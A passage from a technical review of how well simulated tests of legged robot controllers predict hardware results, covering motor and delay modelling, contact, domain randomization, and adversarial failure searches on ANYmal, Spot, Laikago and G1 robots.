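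The researchers then compared three versions of the simulator: the original, the original with random pushes during training, and the improved one with the same pushes. They trained 100 controllers in each and ran the best three from each group on the robot, three times each. All three groups did well in simulation, but only the controllers from the improved simulator did about as well on hardware. Training with pushes didn't make up for a wrong motor model. Leaving out either the motor model or the delay made the controllers fail on the robot.

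Engineers no longer have to take a robot apart to get these numbers. Bjelonic and colleagues' method, which they call PACE, works as follows:

1. **Record.** They hold the robot's body still in the air and make all the joints swing back and forth at a gradually rising frequency. About 20 seconds of joint angles were enough for ANYmal.
2. **Simulate.** They replay the same commands on 4,096 simulated copies of the robot, each with different parameters.
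3. **Fit.** An evolutionary search adjusts the parameters until the simulated joint angles match the recorded ones. Each joint has four parameters (inertia, damping, friction and a constant angle error), and the whole robot shares one delay. A robot with 12 joints thus has 49.

The fit took 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card. The test compared three ANYmal controllers that differed only in the motor model used in training. The controller trained with no motor model lost control within about three seconds of walking forward, and a crane caught the robot. The controllers trained with PACE and with a neural-network model of the motors both walked at about 0.85 metres per second when commanded to walk at 1. The controller that failed at walking could still turn on the spot, so a test of turning alone would have missed the problem.

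PACE could misidentify a weaker motor as a heavier leg, which matters for torque attacks. Bjelonic and colleagues point out that multiplying a joint's inertia, damping and PD gains by the same number leaves its motion unchanged, so they assume that the gains are known. But a motor 30% weaker than specified would move a free leg almost exactly as a full-strength motor would move a leg with 43% more inertia, damping and friction. The two cases behave differently once the robot stands up, because the weak motor has to carry the body's weight. Measuring torque under a known load would tell them apart.

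In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) used data from a moving Spot robot to fit eight simulator parameters, two for joint friction and six for the limits on torque and speed. They ran four command sequences five times each on the robot and searched for the parameters that made the simulated distributions of joint angles, joint speeds and commands most similar to the real ones. They compared overall distributions because moment-by-moment comparison works badly. Small errors build up until the simulated and real robots are doing different things.

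The fitted friction was 0.180 newton-metres for the screw-driven knees and 0.008 for the hips. Spot's top speed rose from 3.7 or 3.8 metres per second (the paper gives both figures) to 5.2 after retraining with the fitted model. The robot could also run with all four feet briefly off the ground, which had previously failed on hardware.

Neither fit included power supply limits. Spot's legs swung more slowly than in simulation because the robot couldn't distribute enough power to the motors. ANYmal ran at about 4 metres per second in simulation but peaked near 3 on hardware, when its battery reached its 32-amp limit. A hard shove can make several motors require a large current at once, so a simulator without a battery model is likely to miss some falls.

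### Delay

A controller always acts on slightly old information. If the delay is long enough, a correction can arrive after the joint has reversed direction and add to the swing instead of damping it. For a movement of frequency f and a delay T, the correction is late by 360·f·T degrees of the cycle. At five cycles per second, a 5-millisecond delay makes the correction 9 degrees late, and a 17-millisecond delay makes it about 31 degrees late.

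Ant has no delay between a motor command and the sensor readings that show its effect, so a search on it tends to miss failures caused by that delay. Tan and colleagues often saw controllers that were stable in simulation oscillate and then fail on the physical Minitaur. To measure the delay, they sent the motor a brief spike and timed how long the movement took to appear in the sensor readings. They then delayed the simulator's sensor readings by the same amount.

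Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, tested how much delay controllers could tolerate on the Laikago, an earlier Unitree quadruped. They delayed signals with a queue and lengthened it until the robot could no longer keep its balance for ten seconds. The limit was about 17 milliseconds in simulation and 16 on the robot. Such close agreement is plausible because the added delay is only software, so a tester can reproduce it exactly in both places.

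The delays themselves vary a good deal between robots.

| Robot | Delay | How the researchers obtained it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitaur, motor loop | 3 ms | timed the response to a spike | Tan and colleagues |
| Minitaur, neural network | 15–19 ms | timed the response to a spike | Tan and colleagues |
| Laikago | under 4 ms | estimated, mostly the network's computing time | Xie and colleagues |
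| Spot | 5 ms | timed messages to the motors and their confirmations | Miller and colleagues |
| ANYmal and Tytan | 7.5 ms | fitted with PACE | Bjelonic and colleagues |
| Parallel-link quadruped | 3 ms | measured how the motor's lag grew with frequency | Hong and colleagues |

Delay can also vary on a single robot, so one figure may not describe it adequately. The Minitaur's control loop ran at rates that varied from 150 to 200 times per second. Lupu and colleagues found that the choice of computer running the program could affect how well learning went on the physical Ant. A tester who replays a simulated failure on hardware should therefore record the computer and the measured delay along with the push.

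### Contact and friction

Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, compared recordings of real impacts with simulations in three physics engines, MuJoCo (used for Ant), Bullet (used for the simulated Minitaur) and Drake. They first fitted each engine's contact settings to the data. For a cube tossed onto a table, the engines reproduced impacts without bounce surprisingly well but generally failed to reproduce bounce. For Cassie, a two-legged robot, landing from a jump, they captured the overall motion, with accuracy limited by differences between the real robot and its model. A simulated fall is therefore less trustworthy if it begins with a foot bouncing off the ground than if the foot lands without bouncing.

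A foot slips when the sideways force on it exceeds the friction coefficient times the force pressing it down. A simulator misses real slips if its coefficient is too high and produces false ones if it is too low. The coefficient is easy to measure roughly by tilting a board covered in the floor material until the foot starts to slide, then taking the tangent of the angle. Most training systems use a range of coefficients instead of a measured value. Tan and colleagues used 0.5 to 1.25, based on typical values for rubber feet on carpet, and left the other contact settings at their defaults. Miller and colleagues used values as low as 0.3, and their Spot stayed upright on soapy plexiglass even after one knee hit the ground.

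A simulator can get the force pressing the foot down wrong even when the robot's motion looks right. Hong and colleagues had their quadruped rock its body back and forth with one foot on a force plate, and compared the result with several simulators. All of them matched the body's rotation to within 5% of its range, but the one with the uncorrected leg model had a typical force error of 27 newtons, compared with about 10 for the corrected versions.

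An error of that size can determine whether a foot slips. If the friction coefficient is 0.5 and the simulated foot presses down with 60 newtons, it can resist 30 newtons sideways. If the real foot presses down with only 33 newtons, it slips at about 17. Comparing videos of the simulated and real robots wouldn't reveal this difference in force, so anyone testing failures caused by slipping needs to measure forces.

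Controllers can also learn to exploit inaccurate contact physics. Some of Lupu and colleagues' simulated Ants earned high rewards by jittering their feet rapidly, which the physical robot couldn't do. If a gait like that survives a failure search, the result is not evidence of how robust the physical robot is, because the robot can't walk that way.

### Estimating the robot's own motion

Ant's controller receives the exact speed of its torso. A real quadruped has to estimate this speed, usually from an accelerometer and the joint angles of the legs on the ground. Small errors can build up quickly. If the robot misjudges its tilt by 0.05 radians (about three degrees), part of gravity looks like a sideways acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared. After one second without correction, the estimated speed would be off by 0.5 metres per second.

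Xie and colleagues saw this kind of error on the Laikago, which drifted across the floor when told to step in place. An operator could cancel the drift by adding a constant to the estimated speed. Controllers trained without speed as an input could walk in simulation, but they withstood sideways pushes of only 22 newtons, compared with 43 for controllers that had it. On the real robot, they often fell sideways without being pushed, and training them with sideways pushes didn't help.

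Tan and colleagues found that Minitaur controllers given the motor angles as well as the body's tilt and rotation rates scored higher in simulation, but lower on the robot, than controllers given only the tilt and rotation rates. They suspected that the extra inputs made the network more likely to encounter combinations it had never seen in training. The two results are compatible because an extra input helps if the robot can measure it and the simulated values resemble the real ones, but can otherwise worsen performance.

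To make simulated sensors more realistic, Miller and colleagues recorded the output of Spot's own motion estimator during a cautious walk. They treated the fastest fluctuations as noise and added random errors of the same size to the simulated readings. Spot could walk without the added noise, but the controllers were more robust with it. Noise that changes at every step tends to average out, so it does not reproduce a constant error like the one that made the Laikago drift. For the Minitaur, Tan and colleagues also included constant tilt errors of up to 0.05 radians. A simulator with only rapid noise will probably miss falls caused by lasting errors, a weakness that Shi and colleagues' attacks on ANYmal exploit.

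### Heat and wear

A simulated robot's physical properties stay the same throughout a test, but a real motor heats up as it runs. The heat it produces is proportional to the square of its current, so 40% more torque roughly doubles the heat. A controller could run the simulated Ant robot all day with every joint overloaded, whereas a physical robot might lose strength or have to shut down. Simulations that leave out heat therefore miss failures, mainly in long tests.

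The physical Ant also wore out in ways that its designers hadn't modelled. Lupu and colleagues report that walking wore holes in the feet until the team added rubbery covers. The feet also ground fine dust off the wooden floor, which changed the friction. Covers and housings cracked, and a leg broke during a learning trial, but the team repaired it within ten minutes. Their cheaper version of the robot has plastic-geared motors that overheat and wear out more easily.

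Bjelonic and colleagues acknowledge that temperature and ageing also shift the values PACE measures, and they suggest updating the fit while the robot runs. Since the recording takes only about 20 seconds, a tester could repeat it before and after a series of trials. If the values differ, changes in the robot, rather than the disturbance under test, may have caused some of the later falls.

### The dispute over randomization

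Measuring these effects takes work, and many engineers rely on domain randomization instead. Tan and colleagues found that it helped on the Minitaur. Combining randomization with the smaller set of inputs gave their best results, and all nine hardware runs stayed upright for the whole test. However, randomization also made the controllers more cautious, and they scored lower on average in simulation.

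Xie and colleagues trained Laikago controllers in a single fixed simulator, without randomization, and these trotted and paced on the real robot without adjustment. Earlier work on the same robot had needed an extra stage of adaptation on hardware. They traced the difference to two design choices: the earlier controllers had no estimate of body speed, and they used a PD gain of 220, compared with 40 in the new ones. When Xie and colleagues removed the speed estimate or raised the gain to 160, their own controllers failed on the robot, even with randomization. They concluded that randomization is "neither necessary nor sufficient" in some settings.

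In simulation, randomization sometimes made controllers less robust. For pacing controllers without a speed estimate, it raised the tolerable delay from 12 to 38 milliseconds but reduced the tolerable extra load from 18 to 9 kilograms and the tolerable sideways push from 22 to 13 newtons. The Laikago's real delay is under 4 milliseconds, so randomization reduced useful robustness to loads and pushes while adding unnecessary delay tolerance.

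The same study compares how much a robot can withstand in simulation and on hardware, which is rarely done. The simulated figures are averages over three controllers, while the hardware figures come from a single controller for each gait.

| Limit before falling | Trot, simulated | Trot, real | Pace, simulated | Pace, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra mass (kg) | 9 | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| Lowest proportional gain (default 40) | 27 | 27 | 23 | 30 |
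| Delay (ms) | 17 | 16 | 17 | 16 |
| Uphill slope (degrees) | 11 | 4 | 13 | 4 |
| Downhill slope (degrees) | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 |

In five of the ten comparisons the real robot failed much sooner than the simulated one, and in none did it last clearly longer, so the simulator's errors were mainly missed failures. Lowering the proportional gain is close to weakening all the motors together, although the damping stays the same. The pacing robot could lose 42% of its gain in simulation but only 25% in reality, so a simulated search would have missed motor faults that make the real robot fall. Part of the difference in tolerated extra mass may come from the test itself, because the experimenters made the simulated body heavier but put a box of bricks on top of the real robot, which also raised its centre of mass.

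Later studies mostly support fitting the robot's own parameters first. Bjelonic and colleagues did not randomize the robot's dynamics, and their controllers worked on ANYmal, Tytan and a small quadruped called Minimal. Hong and colleagues compared the two approaches on a quadruped walking in circles, with five laps for each method. The mismatch between simulated and real speeds was 17.3% with the uncorrected leg model and 9.9% with the fully corrected one. Heavily randomizing the uncorrected model raised the mismatch to 21.5%. Changing the masses and inertias at random couldn't supply the coupling between hip and knee that the model lacked.

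Engineers still have reason to randomize some conditions during training. Bjelonic and colleagues varied the ground friction and pushed the robot, and Miller and colleagues also varied the body's mass. When Xie and colleagues randomized only the delay, by up to 20 milliseconds, their controller worked with a delay of 32 milliseconds both in simulation and on the robot. Much of the dispute disappears when engineers separate the robot's fixed properties, such as the inertia of a leg, from conditions that change, such as the floor, the load or the battery charge. They can measure the fixed properties and randomize the rest.

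The same measurements should set the limits of a failure search. If a simulated Laikago falls with a delay of 18 milliseconds, that is weak evidence about a robot whose delay is under 4 milliseconds. A simulated fall on a five-degree uphill slope would be a much more useful warning, because the real Laikago managed only four degrees.

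## A simulated attack repeated on the ANYmal quadruped

Shi and colleagues searched for failures in a simulation of ANYmal, a quadruped of about 50 kilograms, and then repeated one of the attacks on the real robot. Their attack combines wrong sensor readings, awkward commands and small forces, whereas the Ant study scaled joint torques.

Shi and colleagues attacked two main controllers. The first, which they chose as a simple example, is a small "blind" network that receives 48 numbers about the robot's own motion and the user's command, and nothing about the terrain. Most of their push tests used this network or a similar one. The second controller, by Takahiro Miki and colleagues, receives 341 numbers, 208 of them terrain heights around the robot. It was part of the winning entry in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in tunnels and caves, and it rarely fails in the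 field. Only this second controller ran on the physical robot.

### Rewarding falls

The adversary is another neural network. At each control step it receives the same inputs as the controller and picks the next perturbation. Shi and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(-1_{\text{alive}} + r^{\text{aux}}_t\big)\Big] - \lambda \prod_i \lVert \theta_i \rVert_\infty$$

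The first term costs the adversary one point for every step that the robot survives, so it scores best by causing a failure quickly. The factor γ discounts later steps, and the term with λ keeps the attack smooth. The auxiliary reward gives credit for getting close to a fall:

$$r^{\text{aux}} = 0.1\,g_z + 0.05\,(\omega_x^2 + \omega_y^2) + 5\sum_j \max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\text{lim},j}} - 1\Big)$$

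Here g_z is −1 when the robot is upright and rises as it tips over, ω_x and ω_y are the roll and pitch rates, and the sum counts joint torques above their limits. The adversary loses 1.1 points per step when the robot stands upright and still. It loses 0.2 points less if the trunk rocks at 2 radians per second, and another 0.5 less if a joint exceeds its torque limit by 10%.

Shi and colleagues removed parts of this formula to test which ones mattered. Training took 240 iterations with the full formula, 650 without the tilt and shaking terms, and 720 without the torque term, and the adversary learned to make the robot fall in all three cases. Without the penalty for survival, it never made the robot fall, probably because it was rewarded for tilting and shaking only while the run lasted, so a fall would have ended those rewards.

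The adversary mentioned earlier, whose only objective was to lower the controller's reward, failed to cause falls for a related reason. ANYmal's reward includes penalties for faults such as poor tracking and high torques, and these stop accumulating when the robot falls. Suppose bad walking scores −0.2 per step. Another 500 steps would lower the total by 100 points, while an immediate fall would lower it no further. An adversary that minimises the total would therefore keep the robot upright and walking badly.

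This doesn't apply to every reward formula. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) attacked a simulated ANYmal with an adversary whose reward was the controller's with the sign reversed, and it did cause falls. Their controller earned points mainly for forward speed, up to 4 metres per second, with a small deduction for torque. Its average reward stayed positive even under attack, so when it fell it lost the reward it would have earned in the rest of the run. Anyone who reuses an adversary with a different controller should check whether bad walking scores above or below zero. If it scores below zero, the controller may seem hard to topple because the adversary gained nothing by toppling it.

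### Keeping the attack realistic

Without the last term in the objective, the adversary switched abruptly between the largest positive and the largest negative error, which real sensor errors seldom do. The term discourages this by penalizing the product of the infinity norms of the layers in the adversary's network. A layer's infinity norm is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one unit. The product is an upper bound on how strongly the output can react to a change in the input. If three layers have norms of 2, 3 and 1.5, the product is 9, and a change of 0.01 in the inputs can change the output by at most 0.09. Adversaries trained with and without this term both toppled the simulated robot, so the attack didn't depend on the abrupt switching.

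Shi and colleagues also set fixed limits, based on their experience with robots in the field. A perturbation could change by at most a tenth of its maximum per 0.02-second control step, so it took at least 0.4 seconds to go from one extreme to the other.

| Perturbation of the Miki controller | Limit | Largest change per step |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and sideways speed commands | ±0.5 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
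| Turning command | ±0.5 rad/s | 0.05 rad/s |
| Error in roll, pitch and yaw | ±3° | 0.3° |
| Force on the feet | ±15 N | 1.5 N |

The foot forces simulate stumbles and slips. Each is 15 newtons, about 3% of the weight of a 50-kilogram robot. Shi and colleagues did not perturb joint angles because modern joint sensors have negligible errors.

The 3-degree limit on orientation error has the best support. Shi and colleagues compared ANYmal's estimate of its orientation with motion-capture measurements while the robot walked on a flat indoor floor, and the error peaked at almost 3 degrees. They say errors grow on uneven or slippery ground and when something pushes the robot, so the limit is close to what the estimator produces in easy conditions. The Ant study had no such measurement to support its 50% motor error.

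Even within realistic limits, the attack isn't fully realistic, because the adversary chooses three orientation errors and three commands at every step and times them to the robot's stride. A real estimator can be wrong by 3 degrees many times without producing a harmful sequence. Shi and colleagues call the risk of meeting such failures in operation "non-negligible", but they don't estimate how often a harmful sequence would arise by chance. The controller's good record in the field suggests that such sequences are rare.

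The limits in other studies are harder to interpret. Zhang, Duan and colleagues allowed errors of up to 0.125 in all 34 of their controller's inputs, including joint angles and body height, but they don't state the units or any scaling. If an orientation input were in unscaled radians, the limit would be about 7 degrees, more than twice the error that Shi and colleagues measured.

### Standard push tests and human testers

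To see whether the search was worthwhile, Shi and colleagues compared it with four ordinary push tests. The simulated robot, running the blind controller, walked forward at 0.4 metres per second on flat ground. The tests applied a constant push, a random push that changed every two seconds, a maximum-strength push whose random direction changed every two seconds, or a single 0.2-second impact. None of them caused a fall in 1,000 trials. The adversary, with the same force limit of 100 newtons in each horizontal direction, made the robot fall every time.

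Because the force limits were equal, the difference must come from timing and direction. A 100-newton push lasting 0.2 seconds changes the speed of a 50-kilogram robot by 0.4 metres per second, and the controller can recover before the next push. The adversary picked a new force at every control step and could push again while the robot was still recovering. Testing a robot with occasional random pushes will miss this kind of weakness even after many trials.

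People did little better than the random tests. Shi and colleagues recruited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics, taught them the controls and gave each of them five minutes to topple the same simulated robot. The volunteers could push the trunk with up to 100 newtons and override the sideways and turning commands by joystick. Three succeeded, and in their successful attacks the robot survived for 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.38 seconds against a trained adversary. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave this adversary no joint readings and let it change its output only five times per second. It still had far more practice, because its training included a great many simulated falls. The volunteers' results are therefore stronger evidence that a short manual test is inadequate than that people can't find such weaknesses.

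Adversaries limited to commands, orientation errors or foot forces alone failed to topple the simulated robot when it used the more robust Miki controller, but adversaries that combined any two of these, or all three, succeeded. A test programme that tries sensor errors and awkward commands separately could therefore pass a controller that falls when both happen together. A better adversary might have succeeded with only one kind of perturbation, though.

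Neural networks aren't the only controllers with such weaknesses. Shi and colleagues also attacked a simulated Unitree A1 run by a model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans the robot's next movements from equations of motion. The adversary toppled that robot too, using commands and orientation errors within the same limits.

### What randomized training leaves open

Shi and colleagues tested whether domain randomization protects against such attacks by training a controller with random forces of up to 100 newtons that changed five times per second. They then trained a new adversary with the same maximum force, and it toppled the robot.

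The researchers gradually lowered the adversary's force limit until each controller could withstand it. Randomization did help, as the controller trained with random pushes withstood larger forces than one trained without them. Further training against the adversary raised the threshold again, most clearly on difficult terrain. These thresholds are more informative than recording only whether the robot fell, but they depend on the quality of the adversary, because a badly trained one makes any controller look strong.

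Two other groups found the same weakness. Long, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, used random forces to train controllers for a simulated quadruped, then froze the controllers and trained a new adversary against each one. The controllers failed at the first attack. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, reported that a controller trained with randomization for a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid completed 94.4% of its tasks under random disturbances but none under an adversary with the same limits.

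The two G1 figures describe the same controller, and which one matters more depends on where the disturbances come from. A robot that meets unrelated bumps and sensor errors is closer to the 94.4% case. The adversary on the G1 also used information that plays no part in real disturbances, including the controller's inputs and the exact state of the simulation. So the figure of zero is a worst case and doesn't predict how the robot would perform in ordinary use.

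Random training misses these cases because there are so many possible attacks. An attack that lasts one second at 50 steps per second, with six numbers per step, consists of 300 numbers. Random sampling will hardly ever produce the few combinations that build on one another, and drawing more samples from the same distribution barely changes that. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* describes a partial remedy that needs no adversary. During training, random neural networks turn the robot's state into extra joint torques, so the disturbances depend on the robot's motion. The method can imitate effects such as springy joints, which no setting of the usual mass and friction parameters would produce.

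### The test on the robot

For the hardware test, Shi and colleagues used an adversary that controlled only commands and orientation errors. They left out the foot forces because they couldn't reproduce them accurately on the robot. Software can add commands and orientation errors to the controller's inputs in the same way in a simulator and on a robot. The same is true of the added delay in Xie and colleagues' Laikago tests.

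They ran the attack on flat ground, first at full strength and then with the orientation errors scaled down.

| Largest orientation error added | Simulated ANYmal | Physical ANYmal |
|---|---|---|
| 2° | stayed up | stayed up |
| 3° | fell | lost its balance; the run stopped before it hit the ground |

The simulated and physical robots agreed on both rows, which is better evidence than one reproduced fall would be. A physical robot much more fragile than the simulated one should have failed at 2 degrees, and a much sturdier one should have survived 3. The simulator therefore placed the robot's limit for this attack in roughly the right range, but that range is fairly wide. A simulated limit of 2.1 degrees and a real one of 2.9 would give the same table, even though the real robot would tolerate errors 38% larger.

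The 2-degree test shows that this attack needs larger errors to work, but not that ANYmal is safe from all errors below 2 degrees. Shi and colleagues scaled down an existing attack and don't report training a new adversary with a 2-degree limit. A search designed for smaller errors might have found a different sequence that works.

Shi and colleagues do not report how many times they repeated either condition. The robot may have failed at 3 degrees every time or only once. This matters a great deal near a threshold, where small differences in foot placement can decide whether the robot recovers. Without counts, nobody can calculate a failure rate or a confidence interval.

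Stopping the run early protected an expensive robot, but it means the failure was a judgement that the robot was about to fall, not an observed fall. Shi and colleagues don't state what triggered the stop. This matters because a robot that has tipped a long way will almost certainly fall, while one that has only stumbled may recover. A fixed rule, such as stopping at a tilt angle from which the controller has never recovered, would remove most of the doubt if the simulator used it too.

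Recording the rest of the fall would have added little. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching (2026)*, which describes how to fit simulators to recorded robot motion, explains that an unstable robot can fall in many different ways. Falls with the same cause may look quite different, and similar falls may have different causes. The useful comparison is between the moments before the robot loses its balance. Shi and colleagues plotted the joint angles from the simulated and real runs side by side, but they don't report a measure of how closely they match.

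The two tests also differ in a way the table doesn't show, because the physical robot has its own orientation error. This error can reach almost 3 degrees on flat ground, and Shi and colleagues don't report removing it. If they left it in, the controller received the natural error plus the added one, and the total could have approached 5 degrees in the 2-degree test and 6 in the 3-degree test. The robot would then have survived some errors larger than 3 degrees, which would mean the timing of an error matters at least as much as its size. A tester could check this by recording the robot's true orientation with motion capture during the attack.

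The adversary also complicates a replay because it chooses each perturbation from the robot's current state. The physical robot may therefore receive a different sequence from the simulated one as soon as their motions diverge. Shi and colleagues don't make clear whether the network ran live during the hardware test or whether they played back a recording. Running it live tests whether the strategy transfers, whereas a recording tests one exact sequence, which is harder to reproduce because its timing may no longer fit the robot's stride.

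The controller failed the 3-degree test both in simulation and on the robot, and passed the 2-degree test in both. No failure occurred only in simulation or only on the robot, but with two conditions there was hardly any chance of finding one. The experiment supports Shi and colleagues' conclusion that weaknesses found in simulation "do reflect the controller's weaknesses in the real world" for the one weakness they tested. It can't show what share of simulated failures would transfer to the robot, or how many real failures the simulator misses.

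Flat ground may also have been the easy case. In simulation, an adversary given the terrain heights turned the robot towards the edge of a staircase, then used the stairs to topple it. Nobody tried this attack on the physical ANYmal. It would have been a harder test of the simulator, since the outcome depends on how the feet meet the edge of a step.

### The retrained controller

Shi and colleagues next used the adversary to improve the Miki controller. They continued training it in simulation, where a robot had a 5% probability of facing the adversary instead of random disturbances. The adversary now used all three kinds of perturbation. They kept this probability low because too many attacks make a controller overcautious. Domain randomization has a similar drawback. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots (2026)* explains that it produces an average solution that isn't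 tailored to any particular robot or environment.

The extra training did little harm to performance. Across flat ground, rough ground, stairs and random stones, the average error in following speed commands changed by at most 0.008 metres per second. Average joint torque rose by at most 0.42 newton-metres, and on rough ground it fell by 1.76.

A new adversary then failed to topple the retrained controller in simulation, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The physical robot also withstood the new attacks while an operator disturbed it further. This hardware test is limited evidence of robustness because it repeated attacks that had already failed in simulation and did not test any that the search missed. Retraining can leave a controller vulnerable to other attacks. For example, after Shi and colleagues retrained the simpler blind controller against pushes from one side, a new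 adversary toppled it by pushing from the other.

The tests on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress are more persuasive because they compare the original and retrained controllers on the physical robot. The robot quickly lost its balance on both surfaces with the original controller but stayed upright with the retrained one. Neither surface was part of the attack, although the simulated foot forces were meant to imitate slips. With the retrained controller, the robot also walked outdoors over rough slopes, slippery ditches, sand and stony mountain roads. Shi and colleagues give no trial counts for any of these tests.

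The retrained controller had more training than the original, and some of its improvement may have come from that alone, as it did for Ayabe and colleagues' Ant controller. Giving the Miki controller the same amount of extra training without an adversary would have shown how much the attacks contributed to the improvement.

Shi and colleagues did not attack the controller's 208 terrain heights, but they expect these to be vulnerable too. *PROOF (2026)*, a study of quadrupeds that walk using vision, describes how corrupted terrain readings can cause collisions and falls. Its training method randomly hides parts of the terrain map so that the controller learns to rely on its sense of the robot's own motion instead. An attack on terrain readings would be as easy to repeat on hardware as one on orientation, because both consist only of numbers.

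### Adversarial training since 2024

Later researchers have mostly used adversaries to train better controllers. Several tested those controllers on physical robots but ran the adversary only in simulation.

Long and colleagues trained a quadruped controller together with an adversary that pushes the robot's trunk with up to 100 newtons. The adversary maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma_2^t\big(C_t - \eta\,\lVert d_t \rVert_2\big)\Big]$$

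where C is the shortfall between the best possible task reward and the actual one, ‖d‖₂ is the strength of the force, η is the price per newton, and γ₂ discounts later steps. A stronger push therefore pays only if the extra damage outweighs the extra charge. The controller's training includes a matching constraint, taken from a branch of control theory called H-infinity control, which limits the damage that a push of a given strength may do. Without this constraint, adversarial training failed badly, and the resulting controller fell immediately even under random forces.

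In simulation, Long and colleagues ran every comparison 32 times. Their controller withstood repeated attacks from an adversary trained specifically against it, while the alternatives failed immediately. They also tested the controller on a physical Unitree Aliengo, which climbed stairs and slopes while people kicked it and dragged it by the trunk and legs, and they trained a Unitree A1 to stand on its hind legs under similar treatment. They published a video of their controller on a greased floor next to the robot's built-in one. These hardware demonstrations have no trial counts, and a person's kicks lack the precise timing of the simulated adversary's forces. The demonstrations show that the controller works well on real ground, but not whether it would survive the attacks that defeated its rivals in simulation.

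The G1 study has the best hardware figures. Its adversary can disturb the robot's sensor readings, terrain heights, joint commands and torques, but is penalized for each step on which it intervenes. It therefore learned not to intervene on flat ground and to do so as the robot stepped onto stairs. Zhang and colleagues compared two controllers on the physical G1, one trained with this adversary and the other with ordinary randomization, in 20 trials on each of five surfaces.

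| Surface | Randomized training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Altogether, the adversarially trained controller succeeded in 90 of 100 trials and the other in 64. This substantial improvement on ordinary obstacles suggests that the simulated attacks exposed something relevant to the real robot. The evidence is indirect, though, because the experimenters never repeated an attack on the hardware. Adversarial training could have made the controller steadier in general even if many of the simulated falls were impossible in reality.

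*Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains (2025)* reports a smaller test on TopA, a two-legged robot. The robot completed an indoor course of about 100 metres in 3.1 minutes with adversarial training and about 6 minutes without it. Since both controllers finished, the result is more about speed than falls. A third controller, trained with a simplified model of the leg linkages, didn't finish, so modelling the linkages accurately mattered more for this robot than adversarial training did.

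Zhang, Duan and colleagues ran their attack on ANYmal entirely in RaiSim, a physics simulator. Their strongest attack caused 4 falls in 10 runs on flat ground and 3 in 10 on each of two rougher terrains. Two older methods also caused 4 falls on flat ground, so the fall counts don't show that the new attack is better at toppling robots. Each run lasted at most 4 seconds, which left little time for slow failures to develop.

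### Newer searches that include the robot

A more recent study, *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026), uses the physical robot during the search itself. It starts from the view that failures found in a simulator often don't transfer. The search was for commands that a Unitree Go2 follows badly, where each command consists of a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate. After 2,000 simulated runs and 10 random hardware runs, a program chose 20 more hardware runs in batches of five. Before each batch, it predicted the robot's error from the hardware results so far and adjusted the prediction using simulated results for similar commands. It gave the simulated results less weight when they correlated more weakly with the hardware results. The program also favoured commands unlike those it had already tried.

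About 60% of the commands the method tried on the robot produced failures, compared with 50% for a competing method, a difference of about three runs in a search of 30. Its advantage was clearer for severe failures, which occurred in about 20% of its runs and none of the competing method's.

However, Parashar and colleagues counted a run as a failure if its average speed error exceeded 0.7, and these failures were not falls. Many occurred because the robot approached the cardboard boxes around the test area and its obstacle avoidance stopped it. The simulated robot also ran a different controller from the real one, which used Unitree's built-in software. The experiment therefore can't show how often one controller's simulated failures also occur on hardware. Its method could help answer that question, because it can test the real robot in conditions where the simulated robot succeeds, which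 is where any failures missed by the simulation would be.

*Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* describes a real failure that simulation missed. Under the paper's controller, the physical Digit robot, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, fell whenever it tried to walk backwards. The researchers tried to adjust the simulator until it reproduced the fall, but found no suitable parameters. They also warn that changing a simulated robot's physics in ways unrelated to the real cause can easily make it fall. A simulator altered like that would match the real robot on walking backwards but could be wrong about everything else.

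## How well simulated scores and verdicts predict hardware results

A simulated test can predict a controller's absolute score on a physical robot, such as its walking speed or the share of runs in which it stays upright. It can also predict how several controllers will rank, or give a verdict on a single condition, such as whether a particular push will make the robot fall. An engineer choosing between two controllers needs only the ranking, but a search for failures is useful only if its verdicts are right. Most published comparisons between simulation and hardware concern scores and rankings, and a simulator can predict both well while getting many verdicts wrong.

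### How researchers measure agreement

The usual measure for scores is the Pearson correlation. If controller i scores x_i in simulation and y_i on the robot, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages. It equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and is near 0 when the scores have no linear relation. Any rising line will do, so simulated scores that are all 20 points too high can still give r = 1.

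For rankings, *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), a study of robot arms, introduced the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. Whenever the simulation puts two controllers in the wrong order, the penalty is the difference between their real scores. MMRV takes the largest penalty for each controller and averages these over all N controllers:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j\; |y_i-y_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}[\,i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}\,]$$

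The indicator **1** equals 1 when the order is wrong and 0 when it is right, so a perfect ranking gives zero. Neither measure detects scores that are uniformly too high or too low. To measure such bias, *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of simulated surgical robots, adds the mean bias error, the average of simulated score minus real score.

The following survival rates are invented.

| Controller | Simulated | Real |
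|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70% |
| B | 90% | 75% |
| C | 70% | 50% |
| D | 50% | 30% |

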